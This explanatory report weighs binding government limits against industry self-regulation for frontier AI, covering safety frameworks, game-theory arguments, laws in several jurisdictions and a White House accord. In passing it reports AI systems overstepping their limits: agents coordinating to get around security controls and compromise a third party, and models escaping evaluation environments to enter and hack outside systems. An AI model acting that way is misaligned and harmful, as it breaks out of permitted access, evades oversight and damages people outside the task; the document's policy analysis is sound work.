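# Binding Regulatory Limits or Industry Self-Regulation for AI Safety

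## What binding limits and self-regulation are, and which apply to AI now

AI regulation includes both laws and promises made by companies, and people disagree about which should govern the most capable systems. A binding limit is a legal requirement on how a company may build, test or release an AI system, with a penalty or a block for breaching it. Industry self-regulation means safety rules that companies write, monitor and enforce themselves, alone or through a common body. Much existing law falls between the two and is called supervised self-regulation. Industry writes or applies the rules, and the law lets a public authority check and enforce them.

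The dispute is mostly about frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Because these models are general, a model that drafts contracts can usually also discuss virology, so its intended use is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Developers therefore have to look for potential harms, which they do with evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

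### One test result

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and plans to release it next month. Its staff ask the model biology questions, then watch volunteers with no laboratory training use it to plan harmless experiments that stand in for dangerous ones. The volunteers do much better than a second group using a search engine. The staff write a memo saying that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen. What happens to the release?

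Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists. The volunteers may have been unusually able, or the stand-in experiments may have left out the hard step. People who know the subject well can read the same test results and disagree about whether to release a model, so it matters a great deal whose view prevails.

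Many frontier developers try to settle part of the question beforehand by publishing a safety framework, which says which risks the company tests for and what it will do if they appear. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks rely on thresholds, which are stated levels of computing power, capability or estimated risk at which a duty or a prohibition starts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a template that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025 for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings and require more protection and oversight before work continues, and "red lines", beyond which the risk is unacceptable and the developer may have to restrict further development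 or release. One red line in biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the template names sets of biology test questions for checking it. The model in the example has surely reached a yellow line, but somebody still has to judge whether it has crossed the red one.

Why not leave that to the developer, which knows the model best? The usual economic answer is that the developer does not carry the whole cost of being wrong. An outbreak would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the company. Economists call harm that falls on people outside the transaction an external cost. Some invented numbers show the effect. Say the release would earn $500 million and brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outbreak that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the earnings. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more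 than $100 billion, so the expected loss on its own books is at most $10 million, and the release looks like excellent business. (The sum leaves out whatever good the model does for its users beyond what they pay, which could be large, and a fair calculation would have to include it.)

An official who wants to correct for this faces another problem, information asymmetry, which means that one side knows much more than the other. The developer ran the test, holds the model, and knows how many versions of the test its staff tried before they wrote the memo, while the official knows only what the developer hands over. This is a reason not to take the company's word, but also a reason to doubt that the official would decide any better. An agency that lacks knowledge tends to rely on industry's rules, tests or judgement in place of its own. This is called regulatory deference, and it can be sensible.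 It can also turn into regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees more than the public. A captured agency would read the pathogen memo, hear from the developer that a rival is about to release something similar anyway, and approve the model.

### From company policy to licence

The possible arrangements fall roughly in a line, according to how much of the decision about the release the developer gives up.

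A company bound only by its own policy keeps full control over the decision. After reading the memo and consulting the safety framework, managers may delay the model, add filters that block questions on dangerous biology, or release it on schedule. They may also rewrite the framework before deciding. They don't have to tell anyone outside the company that the memo exists.

Developers can also make safety pledges jointly. According to Zhang and colleagues, seventeen leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a pledge in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance to assess the safety of models before making them public. A developer that had signed a similar pledge would keep its word by running the biology test, but it would still decide for itself how to respond to the result. Other signatories could complain, and an industry body with membership rules could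 perhaps expel it, but nobody could fine it or stop the release.

The first legal requirement is a duty to disclose. The developer must tell the public or an authority how it handles such risks, what it found, or both. It breaks the law if it hides a result it is required to report. If it reports the memo in full and then releases the model as planned, it has done nothing unlawful, and any restraint has to come from customers, investors, journalists or a legislature alarmed by the disclosure.

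If a company only has to disclose its test results, it can leave biology out of its tests when it fears a bad result. A duty to test closes this gap, but someone has to define an adequate test. That is difficult because a quiz and a trial with volunteers can give quite different results for the same model. A duty to test alone also leaves the developer to decide what to do about the results.

Supervised self-regulation is the first arrangement on the line in which an outsider can overrule the developer. California's SB 53, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so a company's own red line becomes legally binding. The European Union's AI Act instead sets the duties in the statute, and a developer can show that it meets them by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means that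 achieve as much. In the pathogen case, the developer makes the first decision, applying rules that it or its industry helped to write. The authority can then ask whether the developer applied them honestly. It might call for an independent audit, in which a body that the developer does not control checks its safety claims. The weakness is that an authority that can enforce only a company's own rules can do little about a lenient red line.

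Under a mandatory standard, a public authority sets the limit. It might require that a model with its safeguards on give an untrained person no more help in obtaining a pathogen than a search engine does. The developer compares its results with that limit and releases the model at its own risk. If the regulator later shows that the model falls short, it can fine the developer or order the model withdrawn. Most of the decision is therefore made before anyone trains the model, and the remaining disputes are about how to measure its results.

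A licence reverses the timing, because the developer cannot release the model until the regulator approves it. It also shifts the burden of proof, or who must show what. With the kind of evidence Bengio and colleagues describe, this shift may matter more than anything else on the spectrum. Suppose nobody can establish whether the model would help an amateur. With the same test and the same uncertainty, the model goes on sale if the regulator must prove that the developer has breached a standard, but not if the developer must earn a licence by showing that the model is safe.

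Caps fit the line less well. A cap forbids models above a stated capability, or models made with more than a stated amount of some input, usually computing power. If a capability cap covered help with pathogens, a clear test result would decide whether the model was allowed, and there would be no application to file. An input cap would apply regardless of the results in the memo. It would allow any model trained with less computing power than the cap, however alarming its test results, and forbid any trained with more, even if harmless. Input caps are attractive because computing power is easier to measure than danger. Some legislators have called for a capability cap. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the British prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.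 The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

Binding limits are not always stricter than self-regulation. A company policy with a low risk threshold could keep the pathogen model off the market, while a licensing office that checks for other things could approve it. Actual legal systems also combine the two.

### The position in December 2026

Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage frontier AI risks were still voluntary at the start of 2026, but a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

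The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. A June 2026 executive order calls for a voluntary framework of early government access to top models, although Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) argues that the practice amounts to licensing. Three major bills are before Congress, none of them law, by the account in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The states have gone further. California's law has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from The Paypers. In the EU, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

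Britain relies on voluntary requests to AI companies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham asks them to be transparent and responsible, and offers them independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he thinks international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, which has no timetable. Data protection, equality, consumer and sector-specific law still apply to AI. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told a parliamentary committee chair in September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

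The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was not reassured. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report published on 18 November, sets out ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of statutory access to models, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop". If the committee is right, a developer in London with the pathogen memo in its files could release the model next month, and no official would have a power designed to let them see the memo or act on it.

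China's system is close to licensing in form. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in place since August 2023, providers of public-facing services able to shape opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 services by 31 October, including 133 added in the previous two months. Another 955 applications that use a model already on file had gone through a simpler local registration.

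To pass China's review, according to Zhang and colleagues, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commerce, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. They judge that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security and do not yet focus on catastrophic risk, and they recommend that regulators require evaluations for it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework does cover biological weapons and loss of human control, but it is non-binding guidance. So the developer with the pathogen memo would face a mandatory review in China, but could quite possibly pass it without being asked about pathogens.

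China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which has a new article on AI, came into force on 1 January 2026, as the Library of Congress noted in *China* (2026). According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), the country still has no single national AI statute, but its state planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up work on a comprehensive one.

In the table, "law" means statutes and binding regulations, "voluntary" means pledges and official requests that carry no penalty, and "proposed" means measures that no legislature or international body has yet adopted.

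| Jurisdiction | What applies in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States, federal | Law: no comprehensive AI statute. Voluntary: early government access to top models. Proposed: three major bills in Congress. |
| United States, states | Law: California's SB 53, in force; New York and Illinois acts, passed and effective from January 2027. |
| European Union | Law: AI Act duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Voluntary: a code of practice as one route to compliance. |
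| United Kingdom | Law: general and sector law only. Voluntary: requested transparency, evaluation on offer. Proposed: Manchester Compact, superintelligence ban. |
| China | Law: registration and assessment before release; amended Cybersecurity Law. Voluntary: company safety pledges. Proposed: a comprehensive AI law. |

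## The case for binding limits set by government

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and nineteen other organisations wrote to US Senate leaders as the Senate worked on AI legislation. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as groups that work only on AI. They asked that any new framework "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory safety standards, that independent bodies audit advanced models whether or not the developer agrees, and that Congress leave the states free to go further.

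They pointed to a summer of incidents involving many AI agents at once, and to several whistleblowers, and concluded that the most advanced systems carry catastrophic and perhaps existential risks. They accepted that voluntary agreements had made developers somewhat more open, but wrote that such agreements "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

The letter is about who should decide, and it names no forbidden capability or acceptable level of risk. It mostly asserts, rather than documents, that technology companies have repeatedly failed to police themselves. Senator Adam Schiff makes the same claim about social media companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and blames a decade of inaction by Congress for leaving them to regulate themselves. Someone who doubts this history can still accept the case for binding limits,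 because its four main arguments would also apply to honest, well-meaning developers.

### A careful firm loses business to a careless one

Suppose two firms are each about to release a model and expect to earn 10. Taking care means holding the model back for more tests and repairs. If only one firm does this, it loses business worth 4 to its rival. If both do it, neither loses customers to the other, and the delay costs each of them 1. Every careless release costs both firms 2, because accidents put customers off the whole industry. A firm that takes care alone ends with 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, and its careless rival ends with 10 + 4 − 2 = 12. If both are careless, each bears the damage from both releases and ends with 10 − 2 − 2 = 6.

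| Earnings of A, then B | B takes care | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 9, 9 | 4, 12 |
| A is careless | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B takes care, A earns 9 by taking care and 12 by being careless. If B is careless, A earns 4 by taking care and 6 by being careless. A earns more by being careless whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms therefore end up with 6 when they could have had 9. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if the managers aren't reckless. Both firms would do better under a law that forced them both to take care.

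Suppose a regulator fines careless releases. Carelessness gains a firm 3 when its rival takes care and 2 when its rival doesn't, so an expected fine above 3 makes care the better choice in both cases. The firms then earn 9 each and neither pays a fine. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so if the regulator catches one careless release in four, the fine has to exceed 12, which is everything a careless firm would earn against a careful rival. If the expected fine is only 2.5, a firm earns more by taking care when its rival is careless (4 rather than 3.5), but less when its rival is careful (9 rather than 9.5). One firm therefore takes care, and the other is careless and profits from its rival's care.

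Some people inside the industry seem to see their position this way. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, even though any of their companies could have slowed down alone. Still, established companies sometimes welcome regulation because it burdens smaller rivals, so a request for rules is only modest evidence that the firms are stuck.

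This result depends mostly on the assumption that a careful firm loses 4 to its rival. If it lost less than 1, care would be the better choice even without a fine, and customers could conceivably bring that about by refusing to buy unreliable software. Care would also be the better choice without a fine if both firms lost more than 5, instead of 2, from each careless release.

The example also assumes a single release. If the firms compete over many releases, each can threaten to be careless from then on if the other is, so a firm that cheats gains 3 once and loses 3 at every later release. This threat keeps both careful if each release matters to them at least half as much as the one before. But it works only if each firm can see what the other did, and a firm that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead has little reason to worry about later releases.

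The fine relies on two more assumptions. The first is that the regulator can tell careful firms from careless ones. If it also fines careful firms by mistake, the only deterrent is the difference between the expected fines for careless and careful firms. The second is that the law reaches every serious competitor. If B is abroad and pays no fine, A takes care and earns 4 instead of the 6 it earned before, while B earns 12. There is then one careless release instead of two, but A's government will face complaints about the lost business.

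To address competition from foreign rivals, Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that countries agree to sell the most advanced AI chips only to states whose regulation of frontier AI an international agency has certified. A country that let its developers be careless would lose access to the chips they need. Belfield thinks such institutions may take years or decades to build, so for now the competition argument is stronger for a country that hosts most of the leading developers than for one that hosts few.

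### Outsiders, credibility and promises

The table counts only what the two firms gain and lose. Suppose that each careless release also costs people outside the industry 20. The table doesn't change, and without a fine both firms still choose carelessness, at a cost to outsiders of 40. Yet the fine that stops them still only has to exceed 3. To change a developer's behaviour, a regulator needs to know roughly what the developer gains by skipping precautions, which is far easier to estimate than the damage from a catastrophe. (It does need some idea of the damage to decide whether a limit is worth having in the first place.)

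AI has already harmed outsiders. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer whom Newsweek interviewed for *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), described an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised a third party's infrastructure. Unlike a dissatisfied customer, who can change supplier, the owner of the compromised infrastructure had no contract to cancel and no say in how the agents were tested. Supporters of binding limits think only a public authority can represent people in that position.

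Some of the bills make the developer pay for damage after it happens. This liability makes the developer bear the losses of outsiders and lets it find the cheapest way to prevent them. But it stops working when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, as in the pathogen example. For harms of that size, supporters of binding limits want a check before release.

The third argument is that outside testing makes safety claims more credible. If two of ten models are dangerous and all ten developers announce after internal testing that their model is safe, the public learns nothing from the announcements, because developers of dangerous models make the same claim as everyone else. Any given model still has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If an outside examiner then tests all ten, passing every safe model and catching three-quarters of the dangerous ones, an average of 8.5 models pass, of which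 0.5 are dangerous. A model that passes therefore has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. Honest developers also benefit, because they can now support their claims with outside evidence.

Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" and that the bill brings in outsiders to check it (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

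This argument supports outside examiners, but it doesn't show that the government should write the standard they apply. A developer could accept independent audits under rules that industry had drafted. Supporters reply that drafting the rules involves the same conflict of interest, and they gained an example in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already under discussion in the House, and thought it arguably made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than existing law does. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Outside criticism evidently had some effect,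 but the critics were relying on a leaked document.

The last argument is that a company is most tempted to reinterpret or drop a safety promise just when the promise applies. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep until the company has one. By then it may have spent heavily on training, and a rival may be weeks from release. The argument would hold even if no company had yet broken its word, though supporters believe that several have. Representative Sara Jacobs says that under the bill "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise".

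The two-firm example shows how quickly the temptation to be careless can grow. Suppose the next model is so important that a firm which takes care alone loses all its business, which is 10 instead of 4. A firm with a careful rival now earns 18 by being careless and 9 by taking care. The gain from breaking a pledge has risen from 3 to 9, so the pledge is harder to keep and a fine of 4 is too small to deter carelessness. If the stakes can jump like this, a fixed penalty needs to be combined with another measure, such as a power to stop the release. Most of the bills that supporters now back include that power.

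### What supporters want enacted

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to the Targeted News Service. Jacobs, Maloy and Representative Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. Two California bills, AB 1 and SB 27, followed on 7 December. They differ a good deal in who would decide and what that person would consider.

| Bill | Who sets the limit | On what evidence | When it would start |
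|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the US Commerce Department, which must approve an advanced model before release | Evaluations by independent verification organisations | No date reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Department, through safety standards and a power to block release | Tests by government evaluators inside the companies | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
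| California AB 1 | The developer first; the state can suspend training, use or release in an emergency | The developer's risk assessment and the work of state-assigned evaluators | No date reported |
| California SB 27 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Monthly accounts of computing use, open to independent verification | No date reported |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, observe that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. The Act fits the credibility argument closely, because a developer would have to satisfy someone else before it could sell anything. Verification organisations would do the testing, so much would depend on who chooses and pays them. An organisation that relies on a developer for future work shares some of the developer's reasons to find the model safe.

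The SAFE AI Act avoids that problem by having government staff do the tests. They would examine a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. This matters because a model used in the company's own research can do damage long before any customer sees it. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which covers cases like the Hugging Face incident.

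The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to state and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Under the wording they quote, each company would apparently set its own bound, and CAISI would require it to have one. How much the bound restricted the company would then depend on whether CAISI could reject one that was too loose.

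Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the federal bills and regard the 18-month wait before most of it takes effect as its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in January 2027, that wait would end in July 2028. Thomas Woodside, whose Secure AI Project sponsors both California bills, thinks, with great uncertainty, that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people doing the research, could begin in 2027. If it did, only the bill's emergency powers would be in force. A new Congress also begins on 3 January 2027, and bills that the old one has not passed must be reintroduced.

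California's AB 1 builds on SB 53, the state's existing law on safety frameworks. In *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) describes AB 1 as SB 53 with evaluators placed inside the companies and real enforcement. Developers would have to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it, and the Office of Emergency Services could order them to stop. In ordinary times this is closer to supervised self-regulation than to a government standard, because the developer makes the first judgement about its own model, but the power to order a stop makes it a binding limit.

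SB 27 relies on how much computing power a developer uses and for what purpose, and needs no test results. Developers would publish each month how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could cap the share that goes to frontier research, require a minimum for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. State Senator Josh Becker, who introduced the bill, wants a way to slow development "when capabilities outpace safety".

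A cap on the share of computing power used for research lets research grow as a developer expands, while a cap on the amount does not. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for research. A 50% cap makes it cut research to 50 units, but if it then doubles its data centres to 200 units, the same cap allows 100. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon likes much of SB 27 but worries about using fractional caps. Mowshowitz thinks the bill could also lead to speed limits and absolute limits on capability. Those would fix this weakness but would be a much deeper intervention.

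*California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that both bills come up for debate in 2027, in a session that begins in earnest on 4 January. An ordinary California statute passed that year takes effect on 1 January 2028, unless lawmakers pass it as an urgent measure or set another date.

Mowshowitz expects opponents to call the bills a gift to the largest companies. He answers that their main restrictions fall only on frontier developers, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Some people at large AI companies favour binding limits anyway. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both bills, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that industry standards "aren't enough on their own" and that governments should define safe development in law in 2027. Their support is what the two-firm example would lead one to expect from people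 at firms that would accept a burden if their rivals bore it too.

### Rules that go out of date

One objection to binding limits is that legislatures can't keep up with the technology. A limit that looks sensible when it passes may be absurd two years later. Thresholds based on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, are a clear example. Belfield wrote that by 2024, 10^26 operations had emerged as the standard trigger for extra scrutiny. He put GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 operations and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase, and thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. A training run would then use two thousand times the threshold amount, and the law would also cover many models that nobody considered dangerous any more.

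The threshold can also miss a dangerous model if better methods produce the same abilities with less computing power. Belfield concedes that significant improvements of that kind would weaken the proposal. AB 1 lowers its threshold to 10^25 operations, which would cover a model the size of GPT-4.

Supporters reply that the statute doesn't have to contain the number. A legislature can fix the parts that should last, such as the duty to meet a standard, the penalty for failing and the agency responsible, and let that agency set the number and revise it as evidence comes in. Belfield notes that compute thresholds were meant to work this way, rising over time so that they affect only a few systems. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes". Under SB 27, officials would also decide where to move the limits.

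This seems to me too easily said if it is taken to settle the matter.

 

An agency that can tighten a limit in a month can also loosen it in a month, under pressure from the same companies and just when they are tempted to break their own promises. Delegation therefore adds flexibility but gives up some of the permanence on which the fourth argument was based. However, an agency must at least act in public and under a statute, while a company rewriting its own policy does not have to.

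Supporters also want state laws as a backup to federal ones. Jacobs calls the federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling", and ARI and its co-signatories urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker national ones. Another federal proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, would do something similar to what they oppose. Newsweek reports that it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years and could conflict with parts of the California bills.

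Delegation also depends on the agency setting sensible numbers, and not every supporter is confident that it will. Mowshowitz writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He endorses it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that bad regulation is now the smaller risk.

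## The case for leaving safety rules to industry

The Trump administration sees bad regulation as the larger risk. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the resulting agreement "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

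Supporters of industry self-regulation want frontier models to be tested. They want developers to write the safety rules and check that the rules work, while ordinary law deals with any damage that still occurs. Since September 2026, they have had a document they can cite for this position.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments.

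The accord has four layers of control. The first is the company's own monitoring, during training and use, of what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. This monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, so it would include the biology test from the earlier example. The second is an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and whether staff fix the problems it finds, so someone other than the testers would read the pathogen memo. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent board committee, which hears from all the others and must make sure the company deals with the problems.

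The memo would probably reach the directors, which many company policies don't guarantee. But none of the layers sets a level of danger at which the company must hold the model back. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects more broadly in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

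Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Like the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, it carries no penalty. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

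The accord had no dates until the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. The table follows Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Company controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Company controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
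| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

(The December list has SpaceX where the September one had xAI. Musk runs both.)

These steps are modest. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. All six companies could therefore meet every date before any auditor had examined a model. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies only to "aim" for the board meeting. Still, whether a company has hired an auditor is fairly easy to check, unlike most safety promises.

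Defenders say the accord's main advantage over a statute is that it exists. Six competitors accepted the same four layers while Congress was at an impasse. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Trump presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety can still govern itself, and that David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Defenders seem to think executives will take more care over a promise they signed than over a rule they had resisted. Executives can also improve the standards at their next meeting without waiting for a vote.

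### What developers know

Trump put the argument from expertise bluntly when he told reporters that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into these models because "they're very complex". The argument rests on the information asymmetry already described, and the recent escapes are perhaps the best evidence for it. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from an evaluation environment and entered other people's systems without authorisation. An inspector who visited twice a year would probably have missed them.

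However, a company can know about a danger and do nothing. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The staff had the expertise that the argument for self-regulation relies on, but the executives overruled them.

The accord also weakens the claim that outsiders can't understand the models, since it requires an outside auditor to assess the controls. If an auditor the company hires can do that, so can one the government appoints, given the same access. Developers' expertise is therefore a good reason to let them help design the tests, but a much weaker reason to let only them decide how to act on the results.

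### Quick rules and slow laws

Company rules can change in weeks. The deadline for hiring auditors falls 93 days after the signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote in July that testing had to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

Laws can also be hard to repeal once they turn out to be mistaken. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technical progress and the lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. If Congress had enacted those proposals, the country might now have an obsolete law. But Congress never enacted them, so nobody knows how badly they would have worked or how quickly an agency would have updated them.

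The speed of repeal matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a proposed limit is equally likely to be sound or mistaken, and nobody will know which for two years. A sound limit brings society 10 a year in benefit, and a mistaken one does 10 a year in harm. If legislators wait two years and then enact the limit only if it is sound, the average gain over ten years is 40, which is half of eight years' benefit. If they enact it now and repeal it after two years if it is mistaken, the average gain is half of 100 minus half of 20, which is also 40. But if repeal takes until the end of the sixth year, a mistaken limit does 60 in harm and the average gain from enacting now falls to 20, so waiting is clearly better.

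The answer changes if the next two years are unusually dangerous. Suppose a sound limit would be worth 50 a year for those two years, because it might prevent a serious accident, and 10 a year afterwards. Even with slow repeal, enacting it now is worth 60 (half of 180 minus half of 60), while waiting is still worth 40. People who think AI could begin to improve itself without human researchers in 2027 are making roughly this calculation.

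Legislators can also make repeal easier by writing an expiry date into the law. If the limit lapses after two years unless they renew it, the loss from a mistake is 20 again, and enacting it now is worth 80 in the dangerous case. This deals with much of the worry about bad laws, provided that legislators renew the good ones.

A company, like an agency, can loosen its rules as quickly as it tightens them. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body rather than leaving each company to adapt alone. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up a body to test models before deployment.

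### Small developers and foreign rivals

Heavy rules tend to favour large firms because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a firm's size. If audits, lawyers and paperwork cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of large AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in the conservative publication The Patriot Post, tells the companies to stop pretending that they need antitrust law suspended so that they "can form a cartel". Both sources show suspicion of these companies more than harm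 to any small developer.

The usual reply is to exempt small developers, and the main California proposals apply only to frontier developers. Another reply, more awkward for defenders of self-regulation, is that voluntary schemes can also favour large firms. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about a separate voluntary framework for testing new models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy. Small companies can't read a rulebook that the government keeps private, as they could a statute. The accord raises a similar problem, because its six signatories will meet to set standards that their smaller competitors may later have to follow.

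Foreign competition matters more to the president. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, writes that Trump opposes restraints because he fears they would weaken the United States against China. The argument is that if American rules are strict, developers will work elsewhere or Chinese developers will overtake them. The earlier two-firm example partly supports this, since the careful firm lost out to a foreign rival that paid no fine.

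Whether developers would move depends on what the law controls. A rule about which models a company may sell in a country applies wherever the company trained them, so the company can escape it only by giving up its customers there. A rule about training or internal use, such as the emergency power in California's AB 1, is easier to escape by training elsewhere. The relocation argument is therefore strongest against limits on development, which many supporters of regulation now consider the most important kind.

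But the argument about China supports self-regulation less than it seems to, because a six-month delay loses the same ground to a Chinese rival whether a developer's own board committee or a regulator requires it. If the accord works, it will sometimes cause such delays. A defender can answer that a company will find precautions that take less time than an official's would and are just as safe. That is plausible, but it repeats the argument from expertise. The administration has also set aside the most direct remedy, an agreement under which both countries slow down. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down such cooperation when he announced the accord, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

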